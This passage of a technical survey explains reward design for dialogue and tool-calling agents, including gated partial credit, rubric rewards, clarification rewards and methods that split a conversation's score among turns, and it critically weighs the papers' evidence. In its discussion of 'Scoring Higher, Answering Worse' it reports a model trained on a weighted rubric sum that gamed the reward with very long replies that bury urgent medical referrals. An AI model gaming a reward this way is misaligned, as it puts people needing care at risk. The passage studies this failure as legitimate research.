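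| With the frozen discriminator of Li and colleagues | 96.4% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| With SeqAvg | 98.1% | 79.8% | 87.9% |
| With SeqPrd | 99.0% | 96.0% | 80.6% |

With DQN, SeqPrd also shortened the average conversation from 8.0 turns to 5.4, and the policy's performance levelled off after about 130,000 turns of training. PPO did worse with discriminators that kept changing than with the outcome reward alone. Takanobu's method reached 79.3% and generative adversarial imitation learning reached 83.2%.

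SeqAvg beat the single frozen discriminator in all three columns, by 1.7 to 3.8 points. Comparing SeqAvg with SeqPrd is a better test of partial credit, since both use the same discriminators and gates. SeqAvg, which gives real credit for a half-right turn, scored 0.9 points lower than SeqPrd with DQN and 16.2 points lower with the warm-started version, but 7.3 points higher with PPO. The best result in the paper that introduced the multi-level reward came from SeqPrd, which gives imperfect turns almost no credit.

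Hou and colleagues suggest that multiplying the scores makes the gradient very steep, which destabilises PPO, while DQN benefits from a more precise signal. They did not test this, though they could have measured the gradients or softened the gates with a smaller $\tau$ to see whether PPO recovered. One weakness of the explanation is that PPO doesn't differentiate the reward function. It uses only the size of the reward, through the advantage, and a bonus that jumps between 0 and 1 adds little variation to an outcome reward that jumps by 120. The cause of the reversal remains unknown, partly because the two algorithms also explored differently: DQN chose at random in 10% of turns at first and 1% later, while PPO did so in 0.1% throughout.

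Much of SeqPrd's 20-point lead with the warm-started DQN comes from avoiding a collapse late in training. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, a warm-started DQN reached 93.7% with their discriminator and 90.6% with the outcome reward, compared with 76.0% and 67.8% in Hou and colleagues' rerun. Li and colleagues tested the best version of each policy saved during training, while Hou and colleagues tested the final versions, after the performance of these two had dropped sharply. Avoiding the collapse is useful, but testing the best saved version would have closed much of the same gap. The same difference in testing may explain why the frozen discriminator reached 98.5% with ordinary DQN in its first publication and 96.4% in the rerun. SeqPrd's 99.0% is only 0.5 points above the higher figure.

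The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the hierarchy. Li and colleagues' reward adds $\log D$, which can be a large negative number, whereas SeqPrd and SeqAvg add a number between 0 and 1. The multi-level model also has a different state encoder. Hou and colleagues report no policy trained on the domain score alone, on an ungated average, or on a single discriminator with the new encoder, so the gain could come from any of these changes.

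The results also include an average reward score, which should follow from the success rate and the number of turns by the outcome-reward formula. Most of the reported scores are about 2 points higher than the formula gives, but the score for the warm-started DQN with SeqAvg is 40.0, where the formula gives 47.0. This puts SeqAvg behind the single discriminator even though SeqAvg succeeded more often and in fewer turns, so the success rates are a safer guide than the reward scores.

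### How accurate are the three scores?

Hou and colleagues also tested the reward models as classifiers. They took 7,372 real state-action pairs from the test conversations and made an equal number of false pairs by replacing each action with a random one from a different domain. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted pairs that were real) with recall (the share of real pairs that the model accepted).

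Li and colleagues' discriminator scored 0.80, SeqPrd 0.87 and SeqAvg 0.88. On their own, the domain discriminator scored 0.88, the act discriminator 0.76 and the slot discriminator 0.80, so combining all three levels did not improve on domain alone in this test.

Every false action in the test had the wrong domain, so a model that recognised domains perfectly and ignored acts and slots would have scored full marks. The test had no case like the premature booking, where the domain is right but the act is wrong, and no case where only the slot is wrong. The main reason for having three discriminators is to identify which part of a turn is wrong, and there is therefore no direct evidence that the model can do this. A suitable test would have been easy to build by replacing Train-Inform with Train-Book in the same state.

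The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also meant to measure how far apart the scores of real and false turns are. The published figures are 3.73 for SeqPrd and 1.00 for SeqAvg, but the standard form of this divergence can't exceed 1, so they must be on some other scale. Even a correct value would mostly reflect that SeqPrd pushes scores towards 0 and 1, which helps only if each score moves towards the correct one.

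Hou and colleagues concede that there is no exact measure of how bad an action is. They infer that SeqAvg is the most accurate reward partly from its success with PPO. By the same reasoning, the DQN results would make SeqPrd the most accurate.

All the policies interacted with one rule-based simulator, using only dialogue acts. No person used the system or judged its turns. A reward based only on Train-Inform-Arrive also can't measure whether the sentence the user reads is clear or whether its arrival time is correct. The experiments therefore support only the claim that a frozen, multi-level bonus can help DQN learn to satisfy this simulator.

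### From dialogue acts to tool calls

No later dialogue system appears to have adopted the three discriminators, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, from the following year, lists the reward functions of more than thirty systems but omits this one. It mentions a 2021 design that divided the work among three agents, which shrank the action space and sped up learning.

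Two papers developed related ideas separately. *An Asynchronous Updating Reinforcement Learning Framework for Task-oriented Dialog System* (2023) uses a hand-written penalty for an act and slot that don't fit together, as when the system asks the user to confirm a slot that has no value. The gates don't include this check. *Rewarding What Matters* (2024) trains a system that generates text. As the system writes out its understanding of the user's request, the reward rises with the share of slots and values it has identified correctly so far. A second reward covers the reply. This method gives partial credit within a turn, but its scoring has no levels that depend on each other.

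Language models made a fixed list of dialogue acts unnecessary, but their tool calls gave researchers a new structured action to score. To search for a train, a model writes a tool's name and arguments, such as find_train(day = Wednesday). The name corresponds roughly to the domain and act together, and the arguments correspond to slots and values. Training sets often include the correct call for each turn, so a short program can compare the model's call with the correct one without a discriminator.

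Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, built a widely copied reward this way. They cut longer tasks into single turns, gave the model the conversation so far and scored its calls with

$$R = 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

Here $r_{\text{name}}$ is the overlap between the predicted and correct tool names, $r_{\text{param}}$ is the overlap between the argument names, $r_{\text{value}}$ is the number of correct values, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible total. The reward runs from −3 to 3, and a correctly formatted answer earns one more point.

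In this sum, a call with the wrong function name can still earn points for its argument and value. If the correct call is find_train(day = Wednesday), the highest total is 3. A model that calls book_train(day = Wednesday) gets the argument and value right, for a total of 2 and a reward of +1. A model that calls find_train(day = Thursday) gets the same total, so booking a train that nobody agreed to earns the same reward as searching on the wrong day.

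Even so, the ungated sum did better than stricter rewards. Qian and colleagues compared it with a version that gave credit only when the whole set of calls was right. They trained three small models with GRPO and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark. Partial credit raised overall accuracy from 36.7% to 46.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 36.0% to 44.1% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 51.4% to 53.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all its attempts score the same, and partial credit makes such ties rarer.

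The benefit did not extend to the benchmark's multi-turn tasks, where the larger Qwen model scored 3.8% with partial credit and 5.6% without, and the other two models scored between 1% and 2.3% either way. Most of the smallest model's overall gain came from detecting when no available tool fitted the request, which it did 56% of the time with partial credit and 12% without. Its accuracy on the benchmark's basic calls hardly changed.

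Gates soon reappeared in *ToolSample* (2025), which scores argument names only if the tool name is correct. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) made the whole reward a gated chain, apparently independently, since it doesn't cite the 2021 paper. The right tool earns 0.4, exactly the right set of argument names adds 0.3, and exactly the right values add another 0.3. Calling book_train instead of find_train earns nothing, and searching on the wrong day earns 0.7. The gates are strict conditions instead of sigmoids, but the model keeps the credit for each level it has passed, as it does with SeqAvg.

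Liu and colleagues compared a gated reward, the ungated sum from *ToolRL* and an all-or-nothing reward that gives credit only for a perfect call, a comparison that was missing in 2021. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 4,000 examples with each reward. On the Berkeley benchmark, overall accuracy was 59.6% with the gated reward, 57.7% with the ungated sum and 53.9% with the all-or-nothing reward. On API-Bank, another test of tool use in dialogue, the figures were 66.7%, 64.3% and 60.5%. The gated reward also led on the Berkeley multi-turn tasks, with 15.4% against 11.3% and 10.0%. Its advantage grew when the researchers added a curriculum, which picks training examples of suitable difficulty. On API-Bank, the gated reward then reached 72.2%, compared with 65.3% for the ungated sum.

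These results support partial credit more firmly than they support the gates. Without the curriculum, giving credit for partly correct calls added almost 4 points on both benchmarks, and switching to the gated reward added about 2 more. Differences of 2 points may be noise, because changing the three weights from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to almost equal values lowered the result on API-Bank by 2.7 points. The gated reward also differs from the *ToolRL* sum in ways other than the gates. For instance, it requires exactly the right set of argument names, while the sum gives credit for an overlap. Liu and colleagues did not test their reward with only the gates removed.

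Practice remains divided. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) applied the scores for names, arguments and values, previously used on small experimental models, to a model with on the order of a hundred billion parameters. *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (October 2026) still uses the sum from *ToolRL* unchanged. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses gating, though it doesn't call it that. It matches predicted calls to correct ones by name and compares arguments only within matched pairs, so a call to the wrong tool earns 0.2 for its format and nothing for its arguments.

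All of these rewards compare a turn with one correct call, so, like rewards for likeness to experts, they take points off a different call that would have served the user just as well. They also measure little about turns in which the system should write to the user. For example, after finding a Wednesday train, the system should offer it and wait for an answer. Liu and colleagues leave turns without a tool call out of reinforcement learning. The reward in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* gives 0 for any call in such a turn and 1 for making none. It correctly gives the premature booking 0, but it would give 1 to a reply that offered the user a bus.

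## Partial credit for an incomplete task

Every turn can look like an expert's while the user still ends up without a hotel. Credit for the completed parts of a task takes this into account. Suppose the task has $K$ requirements, and $z_k$ is 1 if the conversation met requirement $k$ and 0 if it didn't. A graded outcome reward adds up a share for each requirement, while an all-or-nothing reward multiplies the results:

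$$R_{\text{graded}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k \qquad R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1. With equal weights for the train and the hotel, the running example earns 0.5 under the first formula and 0 under the second.

A system can use both the weighted sum and the product. *RubricSearch* (2026), which trains a search agent, bases its reward on the sum and uses the product to identify completely correct answers, which can earn a bonus for using fewer resources.

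### Inform and Success

Each user goal in MultiWOZ lists constraints and requests, and the two standard measures of task completion are based on these lists. Inform measures whether the system offered something that satisfies the constraints. Success measures whether it supplied every requested fact. A system that recommends a suitable restaurant and gives its phone number but omits the requested postcode passes Inform and fails Success.

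Papers report the percentage of conversations that pass. A Success rate of 80% can therefore hide a lot of nearly complete conversations, or none.

### Why a graded score gives more to learn from

Suppose a booking has six details, and the policy gets each one right independently with probability 0.7. The chance of getting all six right is $0.7^6 \approx 0.12$, so the chance that none of eight rollouts succeeds is $(1 - 0.7^6)^8$, or about 37%. With an all-or-nothing reward, those groups give GRPO no training signal. If the reward is instead the share of details that are right, a group gives no signal only when all eight rollouts have the same number right, which happens about once in 5,000 groups.

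Real failures are less independent. If the policy misunderstands a rule, all eight rollouts may fail in the same way and tie under either reward. In *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trained customer-service agents with GRPO, all eight attempts failed in 22.2% of groups on banking tasks, 11.8% on airline tasks and 2.4% on retail tasks. On airline and retail tasks, all eight succeeded far more often, in 45.3% and about 41% of groups, and partial credit for failures can't help those groups.

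Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a success and $0.3f$ for a failure, where $f$ is the share of the correct actions that the agent performed. They subtract small penalties for malformed or repeated tool calls and for very long output. The 0.3 ceiling keeps failures well below successes, but GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in some groups would make small differences between failures count as much as the difference between failure and success. If four failures score 0.10 and four score 0.15, their advantages become −1 and +1, the same as if four rollouts had failed and four had succeeded. Wang and colleagues therefore leave out the division. Their experiments vary the training tasks but not the reward, so the contribution of the partial credit is unknown.

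### A reward that grows with each slot

In *Rewarding What Matters*, Du, Li and colleagues built a graded reward directly on the two MultiWOZ lists. Let $V$ be the set of correct slot-value pairs for the current turn and $\hat V$ the set that the system has written so far. The reward for understanding the user is

$$R_u = \frac{|V \cap \hat V|}{|V|}\,\rho_u \qquad \rho_u = \exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{|V \setminus \hat V|}{|V|}\right)$$

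The fraction is the share of pairs found, and $\rho_u$ is an extra penalty for the pairs still missing. With $\alpha = 1$, a system that has found two of three pairs gets 0.67 × 0.72, or 0.48. The reward for generation, $R_g$, has the same form, with the set $S$ of values the user requested in place of $V$ and its own penalty $\rho_g$. The combined reward pools the two lists:

$$R = \frac{|V \cap \hat V|\,\rho_u + |S \cap \hat S|\,\rho_g}{|V| + |S|}$$

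The formula has no term for invented constraints, so it doesn't penalize a system for adding a price range the user never mentioned. It also treats each turn as a separate episode, so the score measures how much of that turn's part of the task is done, but not how the turn affects the rest of the conversation.

Du and colleagues trained a 780-million-parameter model and compared systems by a combined score, which adds BLEU, a measure of overlap with the human clerk's wording, to the average of Inform and Success. The model scored 111.5 on MultiWOZ 2.0 and 110.9 on version 2.1, against 111.0 and 110.8 for the best earlier systems. On In-Car, a dataset of conversations with a driver's assistant, it scored 109.2 against 107.4, with slightly different measures of completion. On MultiWOZ 2.0, the individual measures differed more than the combined score. Success was 92.4%, 4.4 points above the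 best earlier result, while BLEU was 17.2, against 19.3 and 20.5 for the two strongest competitors. In one published error, the reply contains every necessary value but reads awkwardly, which the reward doesn't measure.

On MultiWOZ 2.0, supervised training alone gave 86.0% Inform and 81.8% Success. Adding only the generation reward raised these to 91.2% and 87.0%, adding only the understanding reward gave 92.1% and 87.5%, and using both gave 96.1% and 92.4%. Each reward improved both scores, but the rewards count the same slots and values as these metrics, so some improvement is unsurprising. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because no run used an all-or-nothing version of the same reward.

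### Rubrics for open-ended conversations

Slot lists exist only for narrow tasks. For open-ended conversations, researchers use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. One well-known source of rubrics is OpenAI's 2025 benchmark HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*).

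Each HealthBench criterion is worth up to 10 points, or as little as −10 if it describes something the model should avoid. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total of all the positive points. Suppose a question about chest pain has criteria worth 2 points for calling emergency services, 2 for urging immediate evaluation, 1 for listing warning signs and −2 for unsafe medication advice. A reply that meets the first two but also gives the unsafe advice scores (2 + 2 − 2)/5 = 0.4. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a single conversation can score below zero, and only the average over all conversations is clipped to between 0 and 1. The conversations have several turns, but the model answers only the user's last message, so the partial credit is for that one reply.

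Ahmadi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on graded rubric rewards, partly to avoid the many zeros that a pass-or-fail reward produces. Accuracy on heart-related HealthBench questions rose from 36.2% to 50.2%. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends rubrics to whole conversations by generating a new one at each turn of an emotional-support dialogue. Its reward averages the criteria within each category and then takes a weighted sum of the categories. GRPO compares replies to the same context, so they all share the same rubric.

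### Credit for asking the right question

In the running example, asking "When do you need to arrive?" would have saved the train booking. A reward for completed parts of the task gives that question no credit of its own, because nothing is complete yet. In December 2025, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, proposed rewarding such questions directly:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{clarify}}$$

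The format reward is 1 if the model correctly marks both its private reasoning and its question to the user, with partial credit if it marks only one correctly. The clarification reward is 1 if a judge finds the question relevant, precise and useful, and 0 otherwise. The training data is about 25,000 synthetic conversations based on MultiWOZ, with ambiguities that the system can resolve only by asking.

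This reward does not score task completion. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate with simulated users rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and its conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. A conversation counted as successful only if it met every constraint. Claude Sonnet 4, which also played the users and judged the questions during training, reached 44.1%.

The evidence for the reward itself is weaker. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of good and bad examples without a separate reward model, reached 45.7%, and its difference from the reward-trained model is well within the variation between runs. Most of the gain may therefore come from data that contrasts asking with not asking. The judge also gives 0 to any turn without a question, even when the system already has all the information it needs. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't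 penalise unnecessary questions, although the shorter conversations suggest that this did little harm in their test.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) removes details from exam-style questions and lists them in a hidden rubric. The model loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that targets none of the missing details. It earns 0.8 for a question that targets some of them and 1 for a question that targets all of them. On the last turn, it earns 1 for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer, and loses 2 for asking another question. This partial credit is coarse, because when six details are missing, asking about one earns 0.8 and asking about all six earns 1.

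Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33.2% to 61.5%. When it gave an answer, it had first resolved every missing detail in 67.9% of conversations, up from 21.4%. It asked unnecessary questions in 3.0% of conversations, up from 0.3%. On another benchmark, the trained model answered clear requests directly only 62.5% of the time, while the untrained model always did. A version trained to correct users' false claims asked unnecessary questions in 46.3% of conversations on that task. The same judge model assigned the training rewards, scored the tests and simulated the users, so the accuracy gains may partly reflect adaptation to that judge.

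### When five details out of six are worth nothing

Suppose a user needs a hotel in a particular area, with parking and internet, for a particular date, number of nights and number of guests. One system books the right hotel for the wrong date, which makes the booking useless. Another gets the date right but books a hotel without parking or internet, which is only disappointing. The table compares the scores these bookings get under six rules, all of which give 1 for a perfect booking.

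| Rule | Wrong date | No parking or internet |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each detail | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Date worth half, the rest 0.1 each | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Equal shares, minus 5/6 for a wrong date | 0 | 0.67 |
| Date (0 or 1) × share of the other five | 0 | 0.60 |
| Product of all six | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 × share of details, if anything is wrong | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Equal shares give the useless booking the higher score. The 0.3 ceiling keeps the same order, but the mistake matters less because both scores are far below 1. Giving the date extra weight corrects the order, though the useless booking still earns half the reward. A deduction removes that credit, but in a longer task the system can earn the points back elsewhere.

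A gate works here as it does within a turn, so credit for other details can't offset a failed one. If the user also wanted a train, a single gate over the whole conversation would erase the credit for a correct train booking because the hotel date was wrong. A separate gate for each booking avoids this.

A perfect booking scores highest under all six rules, so the choice of rule matters most when the policy can't yet get everything right. Suppose it has time for one more question and can ask either about the date or about parking and internet together. Equal shares favour asking about parking and internet because that can secure two details, while the gate favours asking about the date.

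The rules also differ in how much they reward improvement. If the policy gets each detail right with probability $p$, improving one detail by one percentage point raises the expected equal-share reward by 1/6 of a point, whatever $p$ is. The same improvement raises the expected product by $p^5$ points, which is 0.002 at $p = 0.3$, 0.17 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.59 at $p = 0.9$. A full product is therefore nearly useless for training a weak policy. A gate on one detail is much less restrictive, provided the policy sometimes gets that detail right.

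*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests these choices most directly, though on single medical replies instead of conversations. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, varying how the criteria were combined. Coverage is the HealthBench score on the detailed criteria for each question, the kind that training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the reply makes the right decision for the user. A language model judged both.

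| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups, all required | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, all required | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, four levels of credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

With the weighted sum, the model learned to collect easy points. It answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the reply not bury the referral in text. Changing the weights didn't help. Giving credit only when a reply met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, with the same criteria wording. The rewritten groups also had failure clauses, which cancel a group's credit if the reply has a fault such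 as delaying urgent care.

The harm came from scoring small criteria separately and adding up the scores. Partial credit itself wasn't the cause, since giving each group of criteria four levels of credit worked about as well as pass or fail. Putting all the criteria in one group also had a drawback, because about two thirds of GRPO's groups of replies then had identical rewards. No version regained the untrained model's level of appropriateness. The effect also depends on the subject, as the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 7.1 points in general dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

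Benchmarks for agents have started to combine gates with partial credit. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, an agent that fails a mandatory requirement scores zero, and otherwise it earns partial credit. The benchmark reports full passes separately. On its multi-turn tasks, Opus had the most full passes under both judges, but Gemini was ahead on average reward under one of them by 0.005, a gap far too small to establish a winner.

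### A gate in the reward for a simulated user

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, used a gated sum to train a user simulator. Their October 2026 reward is

$$R = \text{quality} \times (\text{coverage} + \text{naturalness} + \text{termination})$$

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies the task description, repeats an earlier message or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's sub-goals that the user conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator rates the conversation as more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise. Termination is 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying everything, −0.2 if the user ends it too soon and 0 if the user never ends it.

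A perfect conversation earns 1 × (1 + 1 + 0.2) = 2.2. A natural-sounding conversation that stops after four of five sub-goals earns 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6. One that conveys everything and ends properly but sounds artificial earns 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2. An otherwise perfect conversation that repeats a message earns nothing, because the gate sets the reward to zero for a few basic faults. Without such a fault, high coverage can make up for low naturalness, and vice versa.

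Because of the negative term, a user who passes the quality check but conveys nothing, sounds artificial and leaves early scores −0.2, which is less than the 0 for failing the check. Adding 0.2 to every termination score would remove this incentive to fail the check.

Gul and colleagues tested the simulator against a stricter standard. A valid conversation had to pass the quality check, end explicitly, cover at least 80% of the sub-goals and be classified as natural by at least one of three discriminators. The share of valid conversations rose from 27.8% before reinforcement learning to 46.2% after. The share was 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real users.

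The share was 20.7% without the naturalness reward, 19.0% without coverage and termination, and 18.1% with only termination removed, all worse than before reinforcement learning. Termination adds at most 0.2 to the reward, but without it only 32.6% of conversations ended explicitly, compared with 82.8% under the full reward. These results support the three terms inside the brackets but don't test the gate, since no run removed the quality check or added it as a fourth term.

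## Dividing a conversation's final score among its turns

A graded outcome reward gives the running example 0.5, but the credit goes to the whole conversation and not to particular turns. Return decomposition splits such a final score into turn-level rewards. For a conversation of $T$ turns with outcome reward $R$, it looks for rewards that satisfy

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T = R$$

If the turn rewards add up exactly to the outcome reward and there is no discounting, a policy that maximises their sum also maximises the outcome reward. The division then affects how fast the policy learns, but not which policy is optimal.

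### Why many divisions fit the same total

With $R = 0.5$ and eight turns, several divisions satisfy the equation. Each turn could get 0.0625, the hotel booking could get 0.5 and the other turns nothing, or the hotel booking could get 1, the premature train booking −0.5, and the other turns nothing. Only the last division marks the train booking as a mistake, but all three have the same total, so the total is no reason to prefer it.

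Fitting a single reward function to more conversations narrows the possible ways to divide each score. If conversations with a premature booking score lower than similar ones without it, the function can fit both totals only by giving premature bookings a lower reward. But the totals can't determine how to divide reward between turns that always occur together. If every conversation opens with a greeting and ends with a goodbye, moving 0.3 points from the greeting to the goodbye leaves every total unchanged.

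Every method therefore needs an extra assumption about which turns deserve credit. Over the past decade, researchers have based that assumption on the similarity between turns, listeners' faces, or a language model's judgement.

### Early methods

Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, assumed only that similar turns deserve similar shares of the final score. They used simulated conversations about restaurants in Cambridge to train recurrent networks, which process a conversation turn by turn and carry a memory forward. Each network produced a number $r_t$ for each turn $t$, and training minimised $(R - \sum_t r_t)^2$, the squared difference between the final score $R$ and the sum of those numbers. The inputs were the system's estimate of what the user wanted, the latest acts by the user and the system,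 and the turn number. The network therefore didn't need the user's true goal, which a system talking to real people never has.

Su and colleagues used the resulting numbers as potentials for reward shaping, which rewards the change in potential from one state to the next. Over its first 1,000 simulated conversations, a policy trained this way learned faster than both a policy with the ordinary reward and one with a hand-made shaping reward that relied on knowledge of the user's task. It also learned faster at the start of a 400-conversation trial with people recruited online.

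RUDDER, a general reinforcement learning method from 2019, trains a network to predict the final return at every step and rewards each step with the change in that prediction.

Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2022), in *[CASPI] Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented Dialogue*, learned turn rewards by comparing conversations in pairs. They trained ten small models on MultiWOZ and, throughout training, had each one predict the clerk's actions in conversations it had not trained on. This produced versions of the conversations that ranged from poor to good. They scored each version with a metric $M$ that combines Inform, Success and BLEU. A reward network then gave every turn a number between 0 and 1, and training pushed the totals $R_1$ and $R_2$ of any two conversations towards

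$$\frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2} = \frac{M_1}{M_1 + M_2}$$

If the metric scores two conversations 150 and 50, the first one's turn scores should add up to three times the second's. Totals of 6 and 2 satisfy this, but so do 3 and 1, so the comparison constrains the turn scores even less than a fixed sum does.

The learned rewards determined how much each turn counted when a dialogue model learned to copy the human clerks. With MinTL, a system built on a pretrained language model, the combined score rose from 97.8 to 108.1. That result used a version of $M$ that gives credit for the share of requested facts supplied. With the usual all-or-nothing Success, the score was 106.8. With the smaller DAMD system, the score rose from 83.6 to 100.7, but Ramachandran and colleagues also added a second training objective, so the MinTL result is cleaner evidence for the learned rewards. They used the same metric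 to train the rewards and evaluate the final system, so these gains are little evidence of whether people would prefer it.

In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) used the listener's facial expressions to supply the missing information. Their data came from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations averaging 31 minutes. After each conversation, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The method, GELI, trains a reward model on two losses at once. One is the squared error between the rating and the sum of the turn rewards. To save computation, GELI estimates that sum from a random sample of turns, using a technique called randomized return decomposition. The other loss pulls a turn's reward towards 1 if the listener's face showed positive emotion in response and towards 0 otherwise.

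Without the second signal, a reward model fitted only to the totals gave nearly the same score to every turn, and the variance of its scores was less than a third of GELI's. Human raters said they would talk again to the original Llama 2 model in 28% of cases, but training it on this reward lowered that to 11%. Training on facial expressions alone gave 26%, and GELI gave 42%.

### Asking a language model to divide the score

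GELI depends on a hand-made rule that a happy face is worth 1 point. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces that rule with a language model and calls the method LLM-GELI. OpenAI's o3-mini receives the transcript of a whole CANDOR conversation and the listener's final rating. The prompt instructs it to redistribute the rating across the speaker's utterances, giving each important utterance a positive, negative or zero score for its contribution. The prompt also requires the scores to add up to the rating, but nothing else enforces this.

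Training requires a score for each reply as soon as the policy generates it, before the conversation has ended and the listener has rated it. A smaller model therefore learns to predict o3-mini's scores from the text of the conversation so far. This distilled reward model has about 400 million parameters and is trained on 360 conversations. PPO then uses its scores to train Llama 2. In a multimodal version, o3-mini also receives descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze, nods and facial expression during each utterance, but the distilled model still receives only the text.

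The reward model's scores added up to the listener's rating much more accurately than those of older methods. The mean squared error, which the paper calls the global loss, was 24.3 for the multimodal version and 25.0 for the text-only version. The best older method, randomized return decomposition, had an error of 172.2, and always predicting the average rating gave 245.5. On the 100-point scale, the reward model's typical error was about 5 points, compared with 13 for randomized return decomposition. The text-only version's small error is surprising, since two listeners can feel quite differently about the same conversation.

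A low global loss is only weak evidence that the reward model divides the score correctly, because the model could predict every rating perfectly and still credit the wrong turns. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* also reports a more direct measure, which compares the average reward for utterances that pleased the listener, judging by facial expression, with the average for all others. There was no difference for the text-only version (−0.001), a small difference for the multimodal version (0.012), and a larger one for the older GELI (0.063), though GELI had been trained on this signal.

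In one published example, a speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. Given only the text, o3-mini scores the question as neutral or slightly positive, presumably because asking shows interest. When the model also has the listener's reactions, it gives the question a clearly negative score.

In the human evaluation, raters compared replies on nine qualities, such as whether they were interesting and whether the rater would want to talk to the system again. On CANDOR, a version of LLM-GELI came first on six qualities and the older GELI on three, mostly by small margins. Raters would talk again to the original Llama 2 in 16% of cases, the text-only LLM-GELI in 20%, the multimodal LLM-GELI in 21% and the older GELI in 23%. The language model roughly matched the hand-made rule, which is useful when nobody knows what rule to write.

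The results were more mixed on other data. On SODA, a set of synthetic social conversations, the text-only version scored below the original Llama 2 on five of the nine qualities. On emotional-support conversations, 40% of raters would talk to the multimodal version again, compared with 17% for the original model, but 77% of its replies made sense, down from 92%. Each reward model and policy comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Small changes to the prompt can also change the scores considerably, according to the paper.

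### Scoring how much each utterance mattered

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, also use a language model, but they drop the requirement that the shares add up. Their policies learn in SOTOPIA, a role-playing environment where two agents talk while each pursues a private goal, such as persuading a friend to share the only blanket on a cold camping night. After the conversation, GPT-4o gives a score $G$ from 0 to 10 for how far an agent achieved its goal. GPT-4o then goes back over the whole conversation and rates the importance of each of the agent's utterances, from 0 for no impact to 3 for a significant one. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, this rating is $A(a_t, \tau)$, where $a_t$ is the utterance and $\tau$ the conversation. The reward is

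$$r_t = G \cdot A(a_t, \tau)$$

The rewards in a conversation with three crucial utterances add up to at least $3G$, so this is a looser kind of credit assignment than return decomposition, which requires them to sum to $G$.

As in LLM-GELI, a reward model learns to predict these rewards from the conversation so far. GRPO then compares 16 candidate replies to the same conversation history. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, is first trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations.

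Yu and colleagues compared this direct method with three others. The example column below shows the rewards for three utterances with importance 1, 1/3 and 0 in a conversation where $G = 8$. The next column gives the average goal score on 14 difficult scenarios after training with GRPO. For the last column, the imitation policy wrote several candidate replies at each turn and the reward model picked one, with no reinforcement learning.

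| Reward | Example | After GRPO | Picking replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | 6.76 | 6.76 |
| Uniform: $G$ for every utterance | 8, 8, 8 | 5.61 | 6.79 |
| Single: $G$ for the most critical utterance | 8, 0, 0 | 6.64 | 7.07 |
| Proportional: shares that add up to $G$ | 6, 2, 0 | 6.74 | 7.20 |
| Direct: $G$ times importance | 8, 2.7, 0 | 7.21 | 6.97 |
| Direct, averaged over three dimensions | – | 7.81 | 6.85 |

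After GRPO, only direct attribution beat plain imitation. Proportional shares use the same importance ratings as direct attribution, but they must add up to the conversation's final score. They may have done worse because each utterance's share depends on the rest of the conversation. If the final score is 8, a crucial utterance earns all 8 when it is the only one that mattered, but 2 when it is one of four equally crucial ones, and the reward model has no information about how many more will follow.

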